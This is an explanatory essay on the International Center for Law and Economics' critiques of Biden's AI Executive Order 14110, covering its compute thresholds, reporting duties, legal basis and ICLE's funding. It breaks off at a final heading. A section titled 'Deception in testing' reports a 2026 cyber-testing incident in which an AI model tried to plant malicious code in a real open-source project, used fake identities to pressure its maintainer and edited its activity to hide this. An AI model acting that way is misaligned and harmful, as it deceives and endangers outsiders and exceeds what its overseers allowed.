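# The International Center for Law and Economics on President Biden's AI Executive Order 14110

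## What did the order require, and who at ICLE responded?

US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a directive on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. Its thirteen sections covered subjects including immigration, civil rights and the government's own use of AI, and one required the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful AI models report to the federal government. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a US research organisation that applies economic analysis to law and regulation, published its first criticism of the order two days after the signing and was still citing it in a filing to the Trump White House in March 2025.

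### An instruction to agencies

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It binds federal agencies within the limits of presidential power, as IAPP's *AI in every home* notes of three later orders on AI. It cannot make new law, and it applies to private companies only where an existing statute gives the president some power over them. The next president can cancel it with a signature.

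Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by October 2023. The free-market R Street Institute's *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*, published the day the order was released, describes the White House as acting unilaterally while Congress struggled with the issue. Biden therefore had to rely on existing laws, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Structural Challenges Loom for Biden’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* calls the result a "battering ram of regulation under existing statutory authorities".

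Most of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which runs to 36 pages in the Federal Register, instructs departments to do things like write guidelines, speed up visas and appoint chief AI officers, and asks nothing directly of private firms. Section 3(a) excluded independent regulatory agencies from the definition of "agency", so Biden encouraged them to act rather than directing them to. The mandatory duties for AI developers are in section 4.2. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act to require the developers' reports. This 1950 law lets the president direct industrial production for national defence and gather information from industry. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict international transactions in a declared emergency, for separate rules on cloud computing.

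### Which models counted

The order's reporting duty applied to "dual-use foundation models". A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many uses. Section 3(k) added further conditions joined by "and", so a model had to meet all of them.

To count as a "dual-use foundation model" under the order, a model had to be trained on broad data rather than a narrow set collected for one task. It "generally" had to use self-supervision, in which a model learns without human labels by predicting missing parts of its training data, such as the next word in a text. It needed at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which the order elsewhere calls model weights. It had to be applicable across a wide range of contexts. Finally, it had to perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it would, on tasks that pose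 a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

The order then gave three examples of such risks:

- (i) substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- (ii) enabling powerful offensive cyber operations, by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws across a wide range of targets;
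- (iii) making it possible to escape human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation".

This list was open-ended because it began with "such as." A closing sentence kept models within the definition even if they had technical safeguards. For example, a chatbot that refuses to discuss nerve agents would still count if the underlying model could give expert help once someone had removed the refusals.

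Section 3(k) is much narrower than the order's definition of artificial intelligence in section 3(b), which the drafters took from an existing statute. Section 3(b) covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, which would include a good deal of ordinary software. But it only defined "AI" throughout the order, and meeting that definition did not oblige anyone to report anything.

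### What developers had to report

Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require ongoing reports from companies that were developing potential dual-use foundation models or had shown that they intended to.

A company had to report its current and planned work on training, developing or producing such models, including the physical and digital security that protected the training process against sophisticated threats. It also had to report who owned and who possessed the model weights, and how it protected them. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model, so a thief who copies them gets most of what the developer has built. The order did not require companies to hand over the weights themselves.

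The remaining reports concerned red-teaming, meaning tests in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm. Companies had to disclose how their models performed in red-team tests and what they had done to improve the results. These tests were to be based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards, which had not yet written it. Until it did, the order's wording required companies to report only the results of tests they had already run on four subjects, so a company that had run no such tests had nothing to report. The subjects were help with biological weapons, discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility that a model could copy or spread itself.

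Section 4.2(a) imposed a duty to inform the government. It did not require developers to seek permission before training or releasing a model, or to publish anything.

Individuals, companies and other organisations that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster also had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, even if they trained no models of their own.

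### The thresholds

Section 4.2(b) left it to the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions that would bring a model or a cluster under these duties, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary was also to update them regularly. Until then interim figures applied:

- for models in general, more than 10^26 operations of computing in training;
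- for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, more than 10^23 operations;
- for clusters, machines in a single data centre, linked by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

An operation here is one basic arithmetic calculation. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would take 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs take longer because they never reach that maximum. At that maximum, the same cluster would pass the biological threshold in under seventeen minutes. Section 4.2 gives no reason for the lower figure, but biological models are usually far smaller than general language models, so the general threshold would not have covered them.

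These numbers mattered more than the long definition in section 3(k). During the interim period, the Secretary had to require reports for "any model" above them, whether or not anyone had shown that it could do something dangerous. The compute threshold was a proxy for danger that was easy to check but fairly crude. A model with 70 billion parameters and worrying skills in chemistry fell below it if the model was trained with 10^25 operations.

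### Cloud providers and open weights

Sections 4.2(c) and (d) were separate from the developers' reporting requirement and dealt with US cloud companies, which rent out computing power, and their foreign customers. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations requiring providers to report whenever a foreign person used their services to train a large model with capabilities that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The report would name the customer and disclose the training run. Providers would also have to bar foreign resellers from reselling their services unless the resellers supplied the same information, and make them verify customers' identities and keep records of names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses. The interim test for such models combined the same threshold of 10^26 operations with a cluster of the size given above. The providers' obligations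 could take effect only after Commerce had proposed and finalised a regulation.

Section 4.6 concerned open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and imposed no duty on developers. It acknowledged substantial benefits for innovation and substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards. The Commerce Department had 270 days to consult the public and report to the president. The job went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy. NTIA's request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), appeared in February with a deadline of 27 March. Among dozens of questions, the agency asked whether a cutoff such as 10^26 operations was a useful long-term measure of risk. The consultation ended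 in July with a report, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

### ICLE, its method and its money

ICLE is a nonprofit that calls itself nonpartisan. It says in *About Us* that its mission is to promote the use of law and economics in public policy debates. Law and economics is a school of thought that judges legal rules by the incentives they create and the costs they impose. In *About L&E Programs*, ICLE places itself in the tradition of Ronald Coase, George Stigler and Gary Becker, all Nobel laureates in economics.

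In practice, the method amounts to a test that ICLE set out in a later filing on AI regulation. A rule should correct a demonstrated market failure, the tool should match the failure, and the benefits should exceed the costs. Requiring a demonstrated failure puts the burden of proof on the regulator. Most of the order's safety provisions were aimed at harms that nobody had yet observed, which makes that burden hard to meet.

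ICLE says that it takes no government grants, does no contract research, and is supported by affiliated institutions, "industry partners" and individuals. Truth on the Market, the blog where ICLE staff and outside contributors publish commentary, has a disclosure page listing companies that have given ICLE general financial support. They include Amazon, AT&T, Facebook, Google, Intel and Verizon, but the page gives no amounts or dates. The bloggers write that they do not regard such relationships as conflicts of interest and that none of them has changed a view for money. InfluenceWatch, an online directory of advocacy groups, states that ICLE does not disclose its donors, which is too strong because the blog names some of them. InfluenceWatch also cites tax filings that show ICLE received $592,000 from the Charles Koch Institute in 2021, and $125,000 from the Sarah Scaife Foundation and $100,000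 from the Computer and Communications Industry Association in 2022.

Amazon, Google and Facebook's parent company, Meta, all train large models, so some of ICLE's supporters had a direct stake in the reporting duty. That is a reason to check ICLE's claims against the text of the order, but it does not show that any of the claims are wrong.

### The documents

Kristian Stout, ICLE's director of innovation policy, wrote most of ICLE's publications on the order. He has sat on a Federal Communications Commission advisory committee on broadband. His first article, *Biden’s AI Executive Order Sees Dangers Around Every Virtual Corner* (2023), criticised the order's definitions and reporting duties, which he thought were broad enough to discourage open research.

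Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, responded on the same blog two days later. ICLE lists him among its scholars and affiliates, without a title, and also carries his article on its own website. Abbott (2023), in *The Biden Executive Order on AI*, gave section 4 only a few lines, called it highly technical, and conceded that the provisions on national defence and homeland security "may be well-grounded". He objected to other parts of the order: the encouragement to the commission to make competition rules for AI, the provisions on equity and civil rights, and the mandates to protect consumers and workers without a showing of likely harm. He wanted those parts withdrawn and the core federal functions kept. His article is evidence of hostility to the order at ICLE, but not of opposition to the reporting requirements.

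The later documents are regulatory filings, which anyone may submit when an agency asks for comment. Stout (2024), *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, answered NTIA's request on the last day allowed. In September 2024 ICLE commented on NIST's draft AI 800-1, about the misuse of dual-use foundation models. NIST had issued the draft on 26 July in response to the order, but the practices in it were voluntary, as the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) explains, so objections to the draft do not concern a legal duty. The last filing, Stout (2025), *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, went to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had asked in February 2025 for ideas for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, as Just Security reported.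 The order was no longer in force when ICLE submitted this filing.

| Date | Author | Subject | Outlet or recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Stout | The order's definitions and reporting duties | Truth on the Market |
| 3 November 2023 | Abbott | Its competition, equity and consumer provisions | Truth on the Market |
| 27 March 2024 | Stout | Open-weight models | NTIA |
| September 2024 | ICLE | Draft guidelines on misuse, AI 800-1 | NIST |
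| 14 March 2025 | Stout | The AI Action Plan | White House science office |

The arguments in the table's five rows overlap. Stout reworked much of his November 2023 article in the NTIA filing, including the hypothetical software developer in a garage, and the comments to NIST repeat passages from that filing.

It is unclear whether ICLE commented on the rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 to formalize the order's reporting requirement. In October 2025, in another filing to the White House science office, ICLE (2025) listed earlier submissions on AI, none of them on that rule. But the list also omits ICLE's comments to NIST, so it is only weak evidence that ICLE did not comment on the rule.

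## Why did ICLE object to the reporting requirements?

Stout believed the order defined dangerous AI so loosely that its reporting requirements could cover ordinary software. He also expected the cost of complying to drive small developers out of open research. He made both arguments in his 2023 article and again to NTIA, and ICLE later used parts of them to criticize NIST's draft on misuse. None of the three documents mentions the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, the main factor in deciding who had to report. The omission is hardest to explain in the NTIA filing, because NTIA had asked about that figure in the request Stout was answering.

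### Could ordinary software count?

Stout based the breadth argument on the order's third example of a serious risk, the evasion of human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation", which he called a catch-all. He concluded that this clause, together with the order's wide definition of artificial intelligence, might make software nobody thinks of as AI count as "dual-use". In the NTIA filing, he wrote that almost any advanced tool for statistical analysis could qualify.

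The text of the order does not support this. A model had to meet every condition in section 3(k), and being AI was only one of them. A program that a hospital uses to predict which patients will return within a month is AI under the order, but it learns from one narrow kind of data, does one job and has perhaps a few thousand parameters, when the order required tens of billions. It fails all three of these conditions, so it would be excluded whether or not it could deceive. Stout knew about the parameter condition, since he quoted it in the NTIA filing a page before the remark on statistical tools.

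His rewording also made the clause broader. In 2023 he wrote of systems that "might circumvent human judgment", and in 2024 of systems that bypass human decisions. Both versions leave out the clause's mention of deception, though a system such as a spam filter can bypass human decisions without deceiving anyone.

ICLE's objection is stronger for large general-purpose models. A language model with 70 billion parameters easily meets the conditions on size and range, and nearly any such model can write a convincing lie. Section 3(k) gives no measure of how serious a risk must be or how much work still counts as an easy modification, so a developer reading it alone could not have told whether its chatbot was a dual-use foundation model. ICLE made a related complaint about NIST's draft, which used the word "deception", a term some people would apply to political parody.

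In practice, the clause that ICLE attacked had little effect on who reported, because a developer could look at the computing threshold instead. Commerce kept that threshold in the rule it proposed in September 2024, which would have required any American company or individual conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations to notify the government, whatever the resulting model could do (Federal Register, 2024).

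### Deception in testing

Stout also told NTIA that the risks of AI were largely hypothetical. That was a reasonable description of deception by AI models in March 2024, but it no longer is.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. The agents had access to the real internet, and the testers had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In the worst case described in UK AISI's *Incident Report*, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused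 the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

That October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reported on simulated replications of the exercise in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

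This is good evidence that the clause describes a real risk, though the case fits the clause only loosely, because the model deceived an outsider reviewing code and not the people supervising the test. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task legitimately. The order would not necessarily have revealed such behaviour, because deception as such was not among the four subjects on which developers at first had to report test results.

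Stout also argued for leaving such risks to developers because they already want to fix them. His example was Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 produced historically inaccurate pictures of US senators. Google switched the feature off, and Stout cited a news report that the company had lost $96 billion in market value. That incentive is strong when a failure is public and embarrasses the seller, but weaker when the harm falls on a stranger, as it nearly did on the maintainer in 2026, or when only the developer knows what a model can do. Economists call harm to strangers an externality, a standard market failure that law and economics accepts as a ground for regulation.

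### The cost to small developers

Stout predicted that companies, including those that did not think the order covered them, would stop discussing their work in public until late in development. Firms whose revenue could not cover both research and legal compliance would have a reason to avoid regulators' attention. He also cited to NTIA the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman's theory of raising rivals' costs, which holds that a large firm can gain from a rule that burdens it if the rule burdens its competitors more.

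Whether the order burdened small firms depends on how much computing they use. A standard estimate for language models is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Here are two examples:

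- A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 operations, about 1/1,200 of the threshold.
- Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a very large open-weight model from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. It took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well under half the threshold.

Neither model would have triggered a report. Stout's developer in a garage would be even further from the threshold. One Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip when Biden signed the order, performs at most about 10^15 operations per second, so it would need about 3,000 years to reach the threshold. The theory of raising rivals' costs therefore doesn't fit the order well, because the threshold burdened the largest firms and exempted their smaller competitors.

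The prediction about secrecy has a similar weakness. Developers know roughly how much computing they will use before training starts, so few would have been unsure enough about whether the threshold applied to them to stop discussing their work publicly. A firm above the threshold would have gained no lawful advantage from staying quiet, because it had to report planned work to the government whether or not it had discussed that work in public.

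Stout could have made a better case from the lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A hundred H100s running at full speed would pass 10^23 operations in under two weeks, so a start-up or a well-funded university laboratory could reach the threshold. The interim test also did not repeat any minimum number of parameters. Stout wrote about AI in science, including the diagnosis of brain tumours, but did not raise this point.

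ICLE's best answer to these figures is that the threshold could change. Section 4.2(b) set no minimum, so a later Secretary of Commerce could have lowered the threshold without asking Congress. This was plausible, since the EU's AI Act, which Stout criticised in the NTIA filing, presumes "systemic risk" in models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds that level. To cover the 7-billion-parameter model, though, the Secretary would have had to lower the threshold by a factor of about 1,200.

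More firms would have met even an unchanged threshold as computing grew cheaper. Commerce expected this increase, and wrote in the Federal Register that its updates "may limit" how many more firms the rule affected. That suggests officials were considering raising the threshold over time.

### Code libraries and published weights

Stout doubted that fully open-source projects could survive the order. He asked why a novice would take up open-source development if the order covered components like TensorFlow and PyTorch. The order did not cover them, because its threshold applied to training a model. TensorFlow and PyTorch are code libraries that programmers use to build and train models, and they have no training runs or learned weights of their own.

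The objection is harder to judge for models with published weights. The order required companies to report how they protected the weights of a covered model, but it did not require them to protect the weights or forbid them from publishing them. A company that had put its weights online could have answered that it was not protecting them and that anyone might have a copy. Still, a government that keeps asking companies how they protect their weights implies that they should protect them.

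ICLE developed this worry in its comments to NIST. The draft's measures against model theft were designed for a developer that keeps its model in one place, whereas open projects spread code, data and control among many people. ICLE feared that applying these measures across the board could shut down many open projects and leave the field to a few large companies with proprietary models. Neither the order nor NIST's draft created a legal duty to secure weights, though the objection would be a serious one against such a duty.

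The order was unclear about people who adapt someone else's model. The interim test applied to any model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations. If a small firm downloaded such a model and trained it a little further, the text left open whether the original training counted toward the firm's total. Commerce's proposal appears to remove the problem, because it counted the operations in a training run, and the small firm's own run would have fallen far below the threshold.

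### The rule Commerce proposed

Commerce first collected information through a mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. On 11 September it published the proposed rule and allowed a month for comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers US export controls, was in charge.

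As the bureau explained in the Federal Register, companies would email the bureau every quarter about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large computing cluster, that they planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that had reported once and had nothing more to declare would confirm this for seven quarters and could then stop. The bureau left biological models to a separate survey. It also proposed to count only clusters with networking faster than 300 gigabits per second, up from 100 in the order.

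The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, which for 15 companies is about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one employee. Commerce's chief counsel for regulation certified that the rule would have no significant impact on a substantial number of small entities. Regulators have a motive to keep such estimates low, but even a burden ten times higher would be a minor expense for companies that can afford training runs of this size.

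Other parts of the proposal gave some support to ICLE's worries about breadth. The bureau defined "company" to include universities, research centres and "any other organized group of persons", so an informal open-source collective would have had to report if it ever trained a model above the threshold. Within a year of the order, the bureau had also added an open-ended fourth topic to its questions, covering other information about safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that raise national security concerns. It attributed this topic to section 4.2(a)(i), but that section lists only three topics in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

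Stout had also warned NTIA that disclosure rules could expose trade secrets and create new ways to carry out cyberattacks. The bureau accepted that the information was "extremely sensitive", promised to keep the reports confidential, and asked the public how it should collect and store them.

The rule was not yet final on 15 November 2024, the date of the copy summarised in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies. Trump revoked the underlying order about two months later.

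### Seat belts and encryption

Stout supported his predictions with a comparison to seat belts. He wrote in the 2023 article that seat belts had reduced the costs of accidents but also increased reckless driving, and that scrutiny of model weights might likewise restrict the flow of ideas. He repeated the point about seat-belt laws to NTIA and cited a web page on the Peltzman effect. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers who feel safer take more risks, and that this cancels some or all of the benefit of safety rules.

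The seat belt comparison does not fit Stout's prediction. Peltzman argued that protection makes people bolder. If the order worked the same way, reporting would make developers feel safer and lead them to release riskier models. Stout instead predicted that they would do less and share less. The two cases are alike only in that people respond to incentives, which is true of every rule. In Stout's 2023 wording, seat belts reduced the costs of accidents.

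Stout's comparison with encryption is too kind to the government. He wrote that policymakers had "embraced an optimism" about encryption and so allowed personal computers and the internet to thrive. But for much of the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. In 1993 the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls with keys that the government would hold in reserve. Cryptographers and companies resisted, the chip failed, and by 2000 the government had relaxed most of the export controls. Stout also wrote that the country only narrowly avoided the wrong path, which is closer to what happened.

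Those policies were also far more restrictive than the order's reporting duty. Exporters of encryption needed permission, which the order did not require of AI developers, and Clipper would have given officials a way to listen to private calls.

Commerce's decision in January 2025 to add model weights to its export controls is a closer parallel to the encryption controls. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains that the new control covered certain advanced closed-weight models. Commerce announced in May that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with parts of it. ICLE could fairly say that a government that starts by collecting information about a technology may go on to restrict it. But this restriction applied to closed-weight models, so it is poor evidence of a threat to open ones.

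### Did open releases slow down?

ICLE filed with NTIA five months after the order and with NIST ten months after it. By then, early signs of projects moving away from open development could have appeared, but ICLE did not name one in either filing that had closed, slowed down or gone private because of the reporting requirement.

Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a very large model, almost nine months after Biden signed the order, but this is limited evidence that the order did not deter open releases, because the model was below the reporting threshold and triggered no report. Commerce wrote in the Federal Register that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Any deterrent effect would therefore have come from fear of future rules, and projects that developers abandoned for that reason would not appear in a list of published models.

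## How did ICLE read the order's legal basis?

The order set no penalty for a developer that refused to report. Stout inferred in his 2023 article that any punishment would have to come from the two statutes Biden had invoked, the Defense Production Act (DPA) and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The inference was sound, but he described the wrong DPA power and did not mention that IEEPA's heavier penalties were unrelated to reports on AI models.

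Stout wrote that the DPA lets the president require industry to prioritise and fulfil certain production orders during national emergencies, and that anyone who refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. He put the penalties for violating IEEPA at civil fines of up to $365,579, or criminal fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. He objected to treating AI as a national-security matter, chiefly because he thought American scientists would lose foreign collaborators, but he did not argue that the order was unlawful.

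### Production orders and information

The power Stout described is in Title I of the DPA, which lets the president move government contracts to the front of a company's queue. Title I also has broader language about making companies accept contracts and allocating materials and services. During the COVID-19 pandemic, federal agencies used it to make companies produce masks and ventilators on the government's timetable, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* recounts.

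Biden's reporting requirement relied on section 705, in Title VII of the Defense Production Act. This section lets the president obtain information and require reports from any person, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that this power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Section 705 does not require a national emergency. Unlike a Title I order, it does not make companies do work for the government.

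Stout's mistake is partly understandable, because the order cited the DPA as a whole and named no section. But the order's phrase "information, reports, or records" closely follows section 705, and section 4.2(a) did not require developers to accept contracts. Commerce confirmed the legal basis in September 2024, when its proposed rule in the Federal Register named section 705 as the authority for collecting the information.

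### Who faced which penalties

| Duty | Legal basis | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports on models, and owners' reports on computing clusters | DPA, section 705 | $10,000, a year in prison, or both, for wilful refusal |
| Cloud companies' reports and identity checks on foreign customers | IEEPA | Civil: $356,579 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal, if wilful: $1 million, and 20 years in prison for individuals |

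Stout's DPA figures were correct even though he attached them to the wrong power, because the Title I penalty clause (the U.S. Code's *Penalties*) has the same maximum as section 705. The fine was tiny for a company that could afford to train a model above the threshold. Commerce's estimate implies roughly 330 hours a year for each company, which at $100 an hour would cost $33,000, more than three times the maximum fine for a single offence. The risk of prison was more serious. The government could also ask a court to order compliance, and a company that ignored a court order enforcing a subpoena could be punished for contempt.

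Biden invoked IEEPA only in sections 4.2(c) to (e), on cloud companies, as the text in the Federal Register shows. He told Congress the same in a letter to House Speaker Mike Johnson the day he signed the order. In it, he tied the cloud provisions to a national emergency over malicious cyber activity, declared by executive order in 2015, and did not mention the developers' reports. A developer that hid its red-team results would therefore not have violated anything issued under IEEPA. Companies such as Google and Amazon, which both train models and rent out computing power, could have faced IEEPA penalties, but only for what they did as cloud companies.

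Stout also transposed two digits in the maximum civil penalty under IEEPA, which was $356,579 in 2023 according to *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2023), a notice from OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions. More importantly, he omitted the alternative maximum in the U.S. Code's *Penalties* (2023), which is twice the value of the transaction. If a cloud company had failed to report a foreign customer's $50 million training run, the civil penalty could have reached $100 million. Stout therefore understated the risk to cloud companies, and he made the risk to developers look larger than it was by listing the two statutes together.

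### Foreign collaborators

Stout argued that global teamwork speeds up breakthroughs, and that putting AI under the "national-security apparatus" could isolate American scientists. He named no project at risk and did not explain how a report to the Commerce Department would end a collaboration. Section 4.2(a) did not stop developers from hiring foreign researchers, publishing with them or sharing a model with them. Other parts of the order encouraged such contacts. Section 5.1, as Abbott noted, aimed to attract foreign AI experts to the United States.

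The cloud provisions would have been better evidence for Stout. The identity checks in section 4.2(d) covered any foreign person who opened an account with a foreign reseller, however little computing that person used. A scientist in Nairobi who rented a few hours through a local reseller would have had to go through them. The checks would have been a minor obstacle, but they would at least have applied directly to foreign researchers.

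Export controls can have the effect Stout feared. The Institute for Law & AI points out that US rules can treat showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so a laboratory with foreign staff may need a licence for ordinary work. The order's reporting duty did not have this effect.

### Did the DPA reach AI oversight?

Unlike Stout, other critics argued that the DPA did not authorise section 4.2. In February 2024 the attorneys general of 20 states wrote to the Commerce Secretary that the DPA allows the government to promote production, not to act as gatekeeper for a new technology. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, developed the argument at a congressional hearing that March. In the transcript, the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024),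 he says that nothing threatened the country's supply of AI, that the reports would not increase that supply, and that the president could not use the DPA to act ahead of Congress.

Chilson's first two reasons would be strong objections to a Title I order but are weaker against section 705. The government does not need to know of a shortage before it studies an industry, since a study is one way to find out whether there is one. A survey also does not have to increase production by itself. Before Commerce published its proposal, the Institute for Law & AI called critics' public objections "legally dubious".

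Mehra (2025) makes a more careful case in *Executive Orders on AI*. Ashley Mehra was a Yale law student and a fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. She concedes that section 705's broad language would give the president significant discretion, but stresses that the information must help to administer the DPA, whose purpose is to secure goods and services for national defence. She takes her test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court reviewed an order by President Clinton on government procurement and looked for a clear "nexus" between the order and the purposes of the statute. She argues that Biden's order fails that test because it was aimed at general social harms such as bias and job losses.

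This argument relies on aims that Mehra quotes from sections 1 and 2, which introduce the whole order. But section 4.2(a) had its own purpose, "to ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defence and the protection of critical infrastructure. Mehra also thinks courts would probably defer to a president who made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Some of Biden's requirements were close to that, so she objects partly to how he justified the reports.

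Commerce gave a fuller justification in the Federal Register, writing that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive. It argued that the government therefore had to know who was building such models, whether they were reliable enough for defence work, how well their developers protected them from attack, and what an adversary could do with them. This is the best defence of the order, and it explains nearly everything developers had to report. It is a weaker defence of the open-ended fourth topic in the proposed rule, because section 705 requires officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they begin it.

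Past use of section 705 gives the order less support. The Institute for Law & AI notes that earlier surveys under the section each covered an industry at a single point in time, whereas the order required reports indefinitely. The bureau responsible for the surveys had last assessed the American AI sector in 1994. When Congress renewed the DPA in 1992, President George H. W. Bush said that using section 705 in peacetime to collect such data would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people in business. His remark does not bind a court, but it shows that doubts about section 705 are much older than the dispute over AI.

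Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, raised a similar doubt when the Trump administration later considered reviewing advanced models before their release. They described Title VII as a "potpourri" of supporting provisions, and its information power as a way to find weak points in supply chains. They concluded that the DPA was a poor basis for making companies hand over a model. Biden had asked only for information about models, which is easier to defend.

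A court might also have applied the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to read a statute as granting a power of vast economic or political significance unless Congress clearly granted it. The GW Regulatory Studies Center warned of this risk nine days after Biden signed the order, and Mehra later suggested that the reporting duty might be economically significant, though she had no cost figures. At $100 an hour, Commerce's estimate of 5,000 hours a year comes to $500,000 for the whole industry, which is very little compared with the $214 billion in annual revenue that Mehra gives for the AI market. Political significance would have been easier to show, since members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills.

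At the 2024 hearing, Representative Gerald Connolly defended Biden on different grounds, saying that Congress was failing to legislate and that the president had an obligation to address an urgent subject. This was a political defence more than a legal one, because Congress's failure to pass a new law does not expand a president's power under existing ones. The Supreme Court rejected such a claim in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* in 1952, when it ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress or the Constitution.

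No court appears to have ruled on Biden's use of the DPA. Nobody had sued when the Institute for Law & AI wrote its memorandum, and in January 2025 Mehra was still discussing how judges might respond to a challenge. Trump revoked the order that month. The text of section 705 probably supported Biden's collection of information, but it gave him weaker support for making the reporting duty permanent.

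### Abbott's article

Abbott, whose article ICLE republished, did raise a question of legal authority, but about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

Abbott's general economic objection was that a market imperfection does not by itself justify regulation, because government intervention can also fail and may leave people worse off. He drew on James Buchanan, a Nobel laureate who applied economic analysis to the behaviour of governments. Abbott argued that the order's regulatory provisions could be justified only if intervention would cost less than the problems it was meant to solve, and he found that nobody in the administration had shown this.

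He was right that the order contained no such comparison. But most of the order told agencies to write guidance or consider rules, and few of those rules existed in November 2023. Agencies usually estimate costs when they propose a specific rule, as Commerce later did.

Abbott's legal objection was to section 5.3, which encouraged the FTC to use its existing powers, including rulemaking, to ensure fair competition in AI and protect consumers and workers. He thought it "almost certain" that the FTC had no authority to make competition rules, and added that no statute specifically empowered it to protect workers. His certainty was premature, because a federal appeals court had upheld the FTC's rulemaking power in 1973. But in August 2024 a federal judge in Texas also held that the FTC lacked the power to make competition rules, and struck down its ban on most non-compete agreements, which stop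 employees from joining rivals. A judge in Pennsylvania had taken the opposite view of the same ban a month earlier. The FTC dropped its appeal in the Texas case in 2025.

Abbott also feared that officials would misuse antitrust law. Section 5.3 directed agencies to prevent dominant firms from disadvantaging competitors, but he pointed out that US antitrust law protects competition, not individual competitors. A large firm that uses AI to cut its costs can lawfully take customers from smaller rivals. Abbott worried that the FTC would challenge such firms under its 2022 policy statement, which he read as claiming power over almost any conduct the agency disliked. But section 5.3 referred only to the FTC's existing authorities, so it could influence the agency's priorities but not expand its powers.

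He set aside the order's security provisions, saying he was not qualified to comment on such specialised topics. So neither he nor Stout questioned whether the DPA authorised the reporting duty.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

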